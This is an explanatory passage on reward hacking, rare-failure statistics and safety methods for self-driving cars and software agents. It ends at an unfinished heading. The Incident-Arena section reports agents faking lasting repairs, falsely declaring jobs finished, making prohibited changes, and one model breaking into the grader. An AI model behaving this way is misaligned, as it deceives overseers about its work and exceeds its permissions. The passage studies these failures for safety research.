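In Sisask and colleagues' self-play simulator, a car loses points if it crosses a stop line while the light is red. The line covers only the lane that enters the intersection. Their policy learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty but put the car in front of oncoming traffic. When the team tested the policy in CARLA and inspected 110 red-light violations, they attributed about 16 percent to this manoeuvre. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the training simulator, counts a violation when the light changes after a car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through an intersection on red but have not yet tested it.

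Simulated physics can also be unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator in which a car can flip its steering from one extreme to the other between time steps. No real steering system can do this, and a policy that relies on it slaloms when it runs on real hardware. The designers added a penalty for such reversals.

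The gaps can be larger when the simulator is a learned model. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which included a fall. The simulators predicted the recordings accurately. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes, but in an ordinary physics simulation the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The learned simulators had no data on falling, so a policy could move in ways that would topple a real robot without losing any reward.

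The researchers tried the common remedy of training several predictors and penalising the policy for entering situations where their predictions disagree. One of the resulting policies stood still and another fell every time. Developers who train driving policies in learned simulators face a similar difficulty, because recordings of good driving contain few crashes.

A planner can also exploit a learned scorer while it drives, by searching for the path that the scorer overrates most. *DriveTTO* (2026) reports that giving six planners more candidate paths raised the score of the best path available, but a single learned scorer then chose worse paths on average. A second scorer improved the choice, but in 118 scenes the full system's path still scored more than 20 points out of 100 below the one the planner would have chosen by itself. Checking the new path earlier in the process reduced this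 to 52 scenes, but it also blocked good changes. The share of zero-scoring plans that the search rescued fell from 51 to 26 percent.

### Temporary repairs by software agents

Software agents are also evaluated, usually by a set of tests. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave ten combinations of leading models and agent software 20 tasks in which part of an online service had broken. The agent had an hour to diagnose and repair the fault.

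An agent can make a broken service look healthy without fixing it, for example by clearing a backlog that will build up again. Incident-Arena therefore grades each repair in two ways. Its *outcome gate* measures errors, speed and successful requests while traffic continues. Its *safety gate* restarts the service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent stayed within its permissions and left protected data intact.

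Of 3,000 attempts, 1,139 passed both gates, and another 990 passed the outcome gate but failed the safety gate. Checking only whether the service had recovered would have nearly doubled the number of reported successes. In some of the 990, the agent had made prohibited changes. In 782 failures, the agent's repair was in place when it declared the job finished but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the fault.

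Most of these agents may have been mistaken about whether their repair would last. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues made the fault return about once a second, so that no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after its check happened to succeed in the second before the fault returned. These checks had the same flaw as a driving score that checks a path only twice. The outcome gate caught all 11 false reports because it kept measuring.

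Other agents seem to have been trying to pass the checks. Some intentionally produced a temporary recovery instead of a lasting repair. An early version of the tasks lacked some of the instructions for submitting an answer, and in that version one model broke into the grading system instead of doing the work.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* that published examples don't show how often leading models exploit the scoring rule or the test environment. Fu and colleagues tried to measure this by having four models judge the same 2,272 attempts. The judges looked for strategies meant to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. GPT-6 Astra flagged such strategies in 3.2 percent of the attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1.0 percent, and Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in none. The judges disagreed even more about milder behaviour, such as looking for solution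 files. Astra rated 68 percent of the attempts as at least suspicious, while Opus 5 rated 15 percent that way.

No human reviewed all these attempts, so it is unclear which judge was most accurate. Fu and colleagues also cite a higher figure from SWE-Marathon, a 2026 benchmark of very long programming tasks, in which agents bypassed the checker in 10.2 percent of runs. The two benchmarks set different tasks and count different things. Other agents had also already searched Incident-Arena for loopholes, and the ones they found were closed.

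## Why rare failures survive training and testing

An evaluator that no system has learned to exploit can still approve a dangerous policy if the danger is rare enough. Suppose engineers change a car's policy so that it pulls away slightly sooner. The change gains 0.02 points on each ordinary trip but costs 1,000 points on one trip in 100,000. The average effect per trip is about

$$0.02 - \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.01.$$

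The average goes up, so training keeps the change. The engineers then test the new policy on 10,000 trips. The chance that the test includes the bad case at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 percent. The other 90 percent of the time, the change seems to gain 0.02 points a trip, twice its true value, and to do no harm.

A longer test would measure the average score more accurately, but the change would still raise it. If the 1,000-point penalty represents a serious injury, a fleet making 500,000 trips a week would injure about five people a week and still score better than before. The change lowers the average only if the penalty is above 2,000 points. A penalty of a million points would be more than enough, but a test of 10,000 trips would still miss the bad case nine times in ten.

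### What a clean record proves

A test without failures does put a limit on how common failures are. Suppose an event has the same small probability $\lambda$ on every mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $(1-\lambda)^n$, which is close to $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

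Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it applies to trips as well as miles. After 10,000 clean trips, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true rate in the bad case above. Lowering the bound to that true rate, one in 100,000, takes about 300,000 clean trips.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, the same cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. They concluded that test-driving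 alone could not establish safety before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate the rule of three requires about 272 million miles. Waymo has almost reached the RAND distance, but it drove most of those miles while running a taxi service, after the release that the evidence was supposed to justify.

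The RAND distance also assumes no deaths. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a fatal collision involving a driverless car in January 2025. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, so its summary doesn't give their number. Each one raises the bound:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
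| 2 | 2.32 |

The national figure is also a poor match because it counts people killed and covers all kinds of road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer one. Its data imply that about 2.2 vehicles are involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operated. Waymo's bound would be below that benchmark with one fatal crash and above it with two. Waymo says it has not driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman puts the distance needed at a billion miles.

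### The curse of rarity

Rare events are as much of a problem for training as for testing. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes how a learning algorithm uses a batch of data to estimate which small changes to the policy would raise the score. Most driving contains no information about a rare danger, but it still adds random variation to the estimate. If a share $\rho$ of the data is informative, including the rest multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least $1/\rho$, which is a million when one example in a million is informative. This assumes that the random variation is about as large in ordinary data as in critical data, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training.

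In the earlier example, suppose the algorithm learns from batches of 1,000 trips. About 99 batches in 100 contain no bad trip and show an average gain of 0.02. The other one shows an average loss of 0.98. The algorithm therefore makes 99 small updates towards the change for every update against it, which is 49 times as large. Many training programs cap the size of a single update to keep learning stable. If the cap is ten times the usual size, the bad batch counts as a loss of only 0.2, and the change seems to gain about 0.018 on average. Raising the penalty to a million points would make no difference, because the cap would cut that loss to 0.2 as well.

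One remedy is to train only on informative data, but developers must first identify it. Liu and Feng argue that crashes alone are not enough. The algorithm also needs near misses, so that it can compare actions that avoided a crash with actions that didn't. Much of the recording of a crash is also uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

A reward function can penalize near misses directly. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining the collision penalty with a continuous one that grows as the time to a predicted collision shrinks. The car then gets a signal on many trips that end safely. The continuous penalty only helps with dangers that involve getting close to something, so it may never apply to a car driving down an empty closed lane.

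In 2022, Liu and Feng judged driverless cars to be significantly less safe than human drivers and blamed this curse. Waymo's crash record has since made that assessment outdated, so the curse evidently doesn't stop a fleet from driving well on average. It applies most strongly to the failures that remain, since those are the rarest.

### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for a rare failure, engineers can have a second program look for one. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced *adaptive stress testing* in 2015 for software that keeps aircraft from colliding, and researchers later applied it to cars. It works like this:

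1. The driving system runs in a simulator, and the search program controls its surroundings, such as how a pedestrian moves and how much noise the sensors pick up.
2. At each step, the search program picks a disturbance, and a model of the world supplies the probability of that disturbance.
3. If the run ends in a failure, the search program scores the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities, so likelier failures score higher. If the car survives, the program gets a large penalty, which is smaller if the car came close to failing.
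4. The search program learns from its scores and tries again, and ends up with the likeliest route to a failure that it could find.

Suppose the car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. There is a one in ten million chance that she sprints out from the pavement, and a one in 100,000 chance that she pauses halfway across just as sensor noise hides her. The first scores −16.1 and the second −11.5, so the program reports the second, which engineers should fix first. In 2018 Koren and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, with fewer calls to the simulator.

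The search method produces examples of failures but doesn't estimate how often the car fails overall, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the car is safe. The search program also has its own proxy objective. If any contact counts as a failure, the program may learn to walk pedestrians into the side of a stationary car. When only collisions count, it isn't rewarded for finding other failures, such as a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

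### Speeding up the simulation

To estimate a failure rate, engineers can make dangerous encounters more frequent in simulation and then correct for having done so. The technique is called *importance sampling*. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter per million, and the car crashes in half of these cases. An ordinary simulation needs about 20 million encounters to produce ten crashes. If engineers raise the frequency of cutting in to one in 100, they need only 2,000. Each simulated crash then counts as

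$$\frac{1/1{,}000{,}000}{1/100} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of a real one. Ten crashes in 2,000 encounters therefore give an estimate of one crash per two million, which is correct, for a ten-thousandth of the work.

The correction becomes unreliable when many variables change at once. If several road users each do something unlikely, their correction factors multiply, and a few runs with very large factors can dominate the result. Liu and Feng cite work showing that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. That is why most such methods in 2022 could handle only short scenes with a few other road users.

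In 2023, Feng, Liu and colleagues described a way around this problem in *Nature*. They removed the uninformative moments from the training data, joined the critical ones together, and trained the simulated traffic to attack only when an attack would be informative. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system, Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a test track. It passed 6 of 14 tests of basic competence and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations, which may be more useful than the crash rate, because a few days of ordinary driving would reveal that a system crashes every 330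 miles. Accelerated tests matter more for systems that crash a thousand times less often.

A simulation's estimate of the crash rate is only as accurate as its model of real traffic, however fast it runs. If drivers actually cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate from cutting in is a tenth of the true rate. Recordings often can't settle the true frequency because the available data often contain only typical behaviour, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. Sarkar and Czarnecki model drivers as people who make imperfect decisions, and use the model both to estimate how likely rare behaviour is and to generate it. But somebody still has to think of the situation, because a simulator without patrol cars that weave across the lanes will never produce a traffic break.

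### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures run to June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
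| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark for any reported injury to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. The first row compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent and now make up about half of Waymo's total.

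Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* notes that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research behind such figures. Waymo responds that the papers passed peer review and that outsiders can get the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the data who wished others would analyse it, but said "no one else has picked up the baton".

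In a later independent comparison, Teoh and colleagues read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. It was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but on very few miles. The mileage figures still came from Waymo. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that no other company has published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

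*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles doesn't settle which human drivers to compare with. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards dense city streets, where people crash more. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the first benchmark and 76 percent fewer than the second, so the choice of benchmark affects how large their advantage is more than whether they have one.

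Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators and compared the more serious crashes with a national sample. Someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. These percentages measure how severe crashes are, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

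Other drivers seem to cause many of the crashes that remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other people. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference. This is some evidence against the possibility that the ratio is low because driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often.

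Some critics want a tougher benchmark than the average driver, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans said Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. They later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. It is therefore still unclear how Waymo compares with sober, professional drivers.

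### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

A self-driving car can crash far less often than human drivers do and still fail every time it meets one unusual situation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, the car always handles it wrongly, and one in 200 of these failures injures someone. A fleet driving two million miles a week would fail 20 times a week and injure someone about every ten weeks. This would add 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72. The rate would then be 81 percent below the benchmark, compared with 82 percent before.

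Failures without a collision don't raise the crash rate. A robotaxi that drives through a work zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, so it slightly lowers the rate. Rivers reports that the closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 involved no collisions or injuries. The workers in the closed lane may have escaped injury only because they were standing out of the car's path. Waymo's comparison would have excluded these incidents even if they had caused crashes, because it doesn't cover freeways.

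Measuring such a failure requires counting how often the cars met the situation and how often they mishandled it. The rule of three then applies to encounters instead of miles. If Waymo's cars met a traffic break once every five million miles, they would have met about 54 in 271.3 million miles. Even if they had handled all 54 correctly, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about one in 18.

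### When earlier miles stop counting

The rule of three requires a constant failure rate across all the miles driven, but a software update can change that rate. Waymo's comparison pools the miles from all its releases. The company argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for reliable statistics. Both points are fair, but the latest release could still be less safe than the average one.

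The release that set off the school-bus violations was in wide use for about two months, or about 17 million miles at two million miles a week. Even if nobody died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 16 times the national rate. Engineers can reasonably assume that a new release behaves mostly like the old one, and so give the older miles some weight. That assumption is least safe in rare situations, where a small change in a forecast can expose a previously harmless flaw.

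Moving to new places and roads also changes which situations are rare. Scanlon and colleagues describe an early driverless service in San Francisco that ran in areas with a lower crash rate than the county average. After its commercial launch, the service moved into denser areas, where the same kind of car met more of the situations in which people crash. The benchmark crash rate for its driving rose to more than 30 percent above the county average.

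Freeways are a bigger change. According to Gizmodo, about a quarter of human driving takes place on them, but Waymo got approval to use them around the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in November 2025. A car on city streets never encounters a closed freeway lane, so a hundred million city miles provide no evidence of how it would handle one. Weather poses the same problem, because the cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and Koopman says most of its data come from places with relatively good driving conditions.

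Some of the older evidence carries over. In its June 2026 update, Waymo (2026) reports 94 percent fewer airbag crashes and 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, a newer city for the service. These kinds of crash are common enough for a few million miles to show a difference. Serious injuries are rarer, so they are harder to judge. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that seriously injured anyone, compared with about 1.9 such crashes expected at the benchmark rate. An average human driver would have had about a 15 percent chance of the same record.

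## Ways to limit the damage from an incomplete objective

Testing will miss some gaps in a car's objective, so designers also need ways to limit the harm when the car encounters one. Some of these change how the car uses its objective, and others take certain decisions away from the car.

### A robot that has never met lava

*Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and illustrates why with an engineer called Alice and her robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to encounter lawns and dirt paths on the way to a target, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think to include a penalty for lava, and a robot that optimises the reward as written drives straight through lava to reach the target.

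Alice chose her reward with certain places in mind, and none of them contained lava. A reward with a huge lava penalty would have produced the same routes there, so her choice says nothing about whether she minds lava. The paper turns this into a calculation. A reward is a list of weights, $w$, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. If Alice wrote the weights $\tilde w$ for a training world $\tilde M$, the probability that she really wants $w$ is

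$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the routes that a robot following Alice's written reward would take in the training world, so $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is how good those routes would be if $w$ were what she wanted. $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing her reward, and $\beta$ is her assumed skill as a designer. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so a $w$ that makes all routes look good gets no advantage.

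No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the calculation. If the robot's initial estimate of that weight didn't depend on the other weights, the robot remains exactly as uncertain about lava as before, although it has learned something about grass.

The robot then has to plan with this uncertainty. It draws a sample of possible weights, $w_1, w_2, \dots$, and picks the route $\xi$ whose worst score across the sample is highest:

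$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \; \min_{i} \; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

Suppose each step subtracts 1 point from a route's score. A short route has four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour has eight steps, none on lava. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10, the short route scores −14, −4 or 6, and the detour always scores −8. The short route has the higher average score, −4, because the good and bad guesses about lava cancel out, but the detour has the higher worst-case score, −8 compared with −14.

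The experiments used small grid worlds with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. The cautious planner reliably avoided lava when the robot could sense it as a separate kind of terrain, and did nearly as well with only 50 raw sensor readings per square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, partly because the inference then had to be based on those labels. A car has a similar problem if its perception software labels a school bus simply as a bus, because the label doesn't show that anything is new.

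The method also avoids good surprises. The paper concedes that Rob would steer around a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The method works only if the candidates include the true reward or something close to it. It also allows only for omissions about things the designer never faced. If Alice's training streets had included school buses with flashing lights and she had forgotten the penalty, the calculation would treat her reward as evidence that she didn't mind passing them.

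*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies a related idea during training. The method keeps several estimates of each action's value and several ratings from simulated annotators, and gives the reward less weight where they disagree. It reduced reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6 percent in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The method relies on rewards being most wrong where disagreement is greatest. If all the annotators check only whether the car hit anything, they will agree that passing a school bus was fine.

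### Putting the rules in order

Designers can also rank their rules instead of adding up penalties. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the system they developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies. If the ranking is complete, the car compares two paths on the top rule first and looks at the next rule only if they tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.

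Suppose a crate has fallen into a car's lane and the car can't stop in time. The car can either hit the crate or cross a double line into an empty oncoming lane.

| Path | Collision severity | Seconds over the double line | Weighted penalty (20 × severity + 5 × seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Swerve | 0 | 5 | 25 |

The weighted sum keeps the car in its lane because the penalty for five seconds over the line is larger than the penalty for the collision. A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above staying in the lane makes the car swerve, even if it would have to stay over the line for fifty seconds.

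A strict ranking of objectives ignores the size of the differences between options. If one path has a two-in-a-million chance of a collision and another has a one-in-a-million chance, the system picks the second even if it blocks an ambulance. Designers can treat such small differences as ties, but then they have to choose a threshold.

The ranking also has to suit the situation. If an obstacle blocks the car's lane and an oncoming car occupies the other, both paths end in a collision. Censi and colleagues prioritize avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault over avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. In their simulation, changing only this ranking changed the path the car took.

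In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well a ranking of 19 driving rules matches human judgement. The rules can be ordered in more than $10^{35}$ ways, so the team ranked groups of similar rules instead. They then compared the ranking with people's preferences between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios. One fixed order matched those preferences 80.9 percent of the time. This is close to the best result that could be expected, since a typical individual agreed with the group's preference only about 84 percent of the time.

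Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to between 85 and 86 percent. Some of that gain was guaranteed, because Chang and colleagues fitted the orders to the same preferences they used to score them. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car, and the fixed order favoured swerving to give them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden manoeuvre would be hard to predict.

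### Safe distances and hard limits

Some rules are strict enough to put a limit on every path. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), developed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is the best-known set. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car hemmed in by others can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore defines what a careful driver owes to others, largely as minimum distances. For a car following another, the usual formula is

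$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car travels during its reaction time, $\rho$, if it starts at speed $v_r$ and accelerates at $a$. The third is its stopping distance if it then brakes at only $b_r$. The last is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes as hard as $b_f$ from speed $v_f$.

With both cars at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), a reaction time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b_r = 4$ and $b_f = 8$, the safe distance is 25.7 metres. If the designers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 15 metres. The formula has no weights to tune, but the result depends heavily on assumptions like this one.

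A car at a safe distance can accelerate or brake freely within those limits. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car that is too close must carry out a fixed "proper response" within its reaction time. According to *ScenePilot* (2026), there should be no accidents if every vehicle complies, and the distances are deliberately conservative. But the 2017 paper warns that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

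The main objection to rulebooks and safe distances, as to any order of priorities, is that somebody must foresee the conflict and the car must recognise it. A car can keep every RSS distance while passing a school bus or driving along an empty closed lane.

A separate safety layer can help with the recognition problem, but it may also keep the system from finishing its task. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), experimenters hid an obstacle from a learned driving system in the CARLA simulator, and the car crashed in every run. Independent safety layers detected the obstacle and braked, but none of the cars completed the route, partly because the test ended each run once emergency braking had stopped the car. In another scenario, one design stalled after braking needlessly hard, while a version that shared information between the two layers eased off the throttle and finished safely.

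A hard limit can also leave the planner with no allowed action. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that this may happen when zero risk is required at every step and the positions of other vehicles are uncertain. Its controller allows some risk, up to a cap, but penalizes it. Rulebooks avoid the problem by forbidding no outcomes and having the planner always choose the least bad one.

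### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

A planner that ranks paths by their average score may choose one that is usually good and occasionally disastrous. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes only. If there are $n$ equally likely outcomes, sorted from worst to best as $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and the designers care about the worst share $\alpha$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i, \qquad k = \lceil \alpha n \rceil,$$

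where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a car behind a stopped van considers three paths, each with ten equally likely outcomes. With $\alpha$ at 20 percent, $k$ is 2.

| Path | Outcomes | Average | CVaR (worst 20%) | Single worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing out quickly | 10 in eight cases, −15 in two | **5** | −15 | −15 |
| Edge out slowly | 6 in nine cases, −8 in one | 4.6 | **−1** | −8 |
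| Stay behind the van | −2 in all ten | −2 | −2 | **−2** |

A planner that judges actions by their average outcome swings out quickly, one that uses CVaR edges out, and one that uses the single worst outcome stays put. *RCSP* (2026), which concerns robots moving among obstacles, makes the case for CVaR. An average can hide a rare danger. A planner that looks only at the worst case may make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour because of one very unusual simulated future, even when nearly every future is safe.

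*RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) added this kind of ranking to an existing driving planner. For each of 64 candidate paths, the system predicts four versions of the next few seconds and estimates ten points on the range of possible scores. The final score is half the overall average plus half the average of the worst 20 percent (the CVaR), minus a small penalty for variation between the four futures.

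| | Original planner | With RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions, standard scenes | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| Progress, standard scenes | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions, hard scenes | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| Progress, hard scenes | 70.0 | 68.7 |

The car made slightly less progress in exchange for fewer collisions. Most of the improvement came from predicting several futures. Without the risk-sensitive ranking, the system scored 93.9 overall on the standard scenes, compared with 93.1 for the original planner. The ranking raised the score to 94.2.

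CVaR makes a rare disaster count for more if the data include it. The policy change described earlier costs 1,000 points on one trip in 100,000 but gains 0.02 points on all the others, so ordinary training keeps it. Training on CVaR would reject it, because the disaster is five times as common among the worst 20 percent of trips, where the change loses about 0.03 points per trip on average. But most tests of 10,000 trips would contain no disaster, and in those tests the change raises both the CVaR and the average by 0.02 points.

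Conditional value at risk (CVaR) can't add what the score leaves out. If the score has no term for flashing red lights, passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing doesn't count as a bad outcome unless there is a collision. This is true however small a share of the worst cases the designers look at.

### Asking a person

When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a person for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that follows its usual policy in situations similar to ones it already knows and asks for help when the situation is unfamiliar. Under certain assumptions, it can avoid catastrophe with a limited number of questions. The agent's designers have to choose how unfamiliar a situation must be before it asks. It can hardly do anything by itself if they set this threshold too low, and it acts alone when it shouldn't if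 they set it too high.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin that shows what can go wrong even when a car requests help. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

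A Waymo sent the company's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus while the Waymo waited for an answer. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

This failure differed from the one in Waymo's December recall. The car stopped correctly and asked the agent about the right thing, and it would presumably have waited if the agent had said yes. But the agent gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it.

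Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its cars can reject advice from remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on such assurances. Waymo and the report may both be right, but about different kinds of advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is harder for the software to reject the answer to a question it asked because it couldn't settle the matter itself.

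The car could still weigh the answer against the cost of being wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts the chance that the signals are active at 60 percent, and that agents give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance is still

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.98} \approx 0.03.$$

If the penalty is 1,000 points for passing a loading bus and 5 for waiting, and there is about a 3% chance that the bus is loading, going has an expected penalty of about 30 points, so the car should wait. If the designers had set the penalty for passing a loading bus at only 100 points, the expected penalty would be about 3, and the car would go. Asking gives the car a missing fact, but the car still needs a sound objective to decide what to do with it.

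Asking for help also works only if something prompts the request. If a car's objective leaves out flashing lights, seeing them won't prompt one, and neither will a scene that the car misreads with high confidence. Some dangers also develop too fast for the car to wait for an answer. Waymo says its remote staff take seconds to answer on average, and that they aren't there to help avoid collisions. At 40 mph, a car travels about 54 metres in three seconds.

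### When every car asks at once

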